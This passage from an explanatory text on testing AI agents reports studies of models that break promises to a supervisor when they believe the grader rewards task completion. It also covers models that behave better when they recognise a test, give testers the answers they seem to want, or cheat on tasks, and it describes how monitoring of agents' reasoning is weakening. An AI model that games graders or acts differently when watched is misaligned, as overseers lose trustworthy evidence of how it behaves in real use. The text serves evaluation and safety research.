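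To separate the two kinds, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy implied the opposite. They then gave both copies tasks that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

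| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend's strength varied between tests. The training run included no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the o3 model that OpenAI released.

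The comparison also uses a metamorphic relation. If an agent acts only on what its developers want, changing its belief about the grader should not move its behaviour towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues trained the belief into the model because a capable model might recognise that a preference stated in its instructions is a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and gave the answer it thought the testers wanted.

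Reward-seeking makes every gap in an oracle more serious. If an ordinary agent forgets to ask for confirmation in 2% of τ-bench returns, the oracle misses those failures, but the failure rate stays at 2%. A reward-seeking agent that has worked out that the oracle checks only the database and a few required words could skip confirmation every time and still get a perfect score. In deployment there may be no grader, or one with different gaps, so the test gives little indication of what such an agent will do.

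### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can also change its behaviour because something it observes suggests that it is being tested. Suppose the test track for the braking car has a sign that the car's camera can read, and a new policy brakes at every step when the sign is visible but otherwise drives as before. Of the 30 starts, it crashes on the test track only from the 4 where no policy could avoid the wall, but on the road it crashes from 15.

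In terms of the model, the state contains one more variable, e, which is "test" or "use". The policy is a fixed rule in both places, but its observation reveals e, so its failure rate can depend on it:

F_test = Σ p(s₀) × O(s₀, test)

F_use = Σ p(s₀) × O(s₀, use)

A test campaign measures F_test, the failure rate in testing. After 598 passes in a row, a tester can conclude that F_test is probably below 0.5%, but this puts no limit on F_use, the failure rate in use. Importance sampling can't correct for the difference, because no test has e = "use".

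Early evidence suggests that telling a language-model agent it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

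Even the 34% may differ from the rate in real use, because the task without the added line was still artificial and the model may have recognised it as a test in some of those runs.

Agents can also do worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared. The tests covered long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

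Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the agents did worse because they guessed wrongly what the test was measuring. If so, a tester can't assume that test results are always too favourable, or apply a standard correction to them.

Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and testers can check it for signs that the model has recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this examination linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published results give little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look more or less safe, or by how much.

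*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found, in its own pre-release testing, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The monitors it describes are often other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, testers will find it harder to tell whether an agent passed because it behaves well or because it recognised the test.

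Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids having to know what the agent recognised. The comparison requires an oracle that works on records of real use. τ-bench's oracle would not work on them, because it needs a list of reference actions, which real customers don't provide. A tester can instead check whether the agent's report matches its tool log, which requires no such list, and compare the failure rates in tests and real use.
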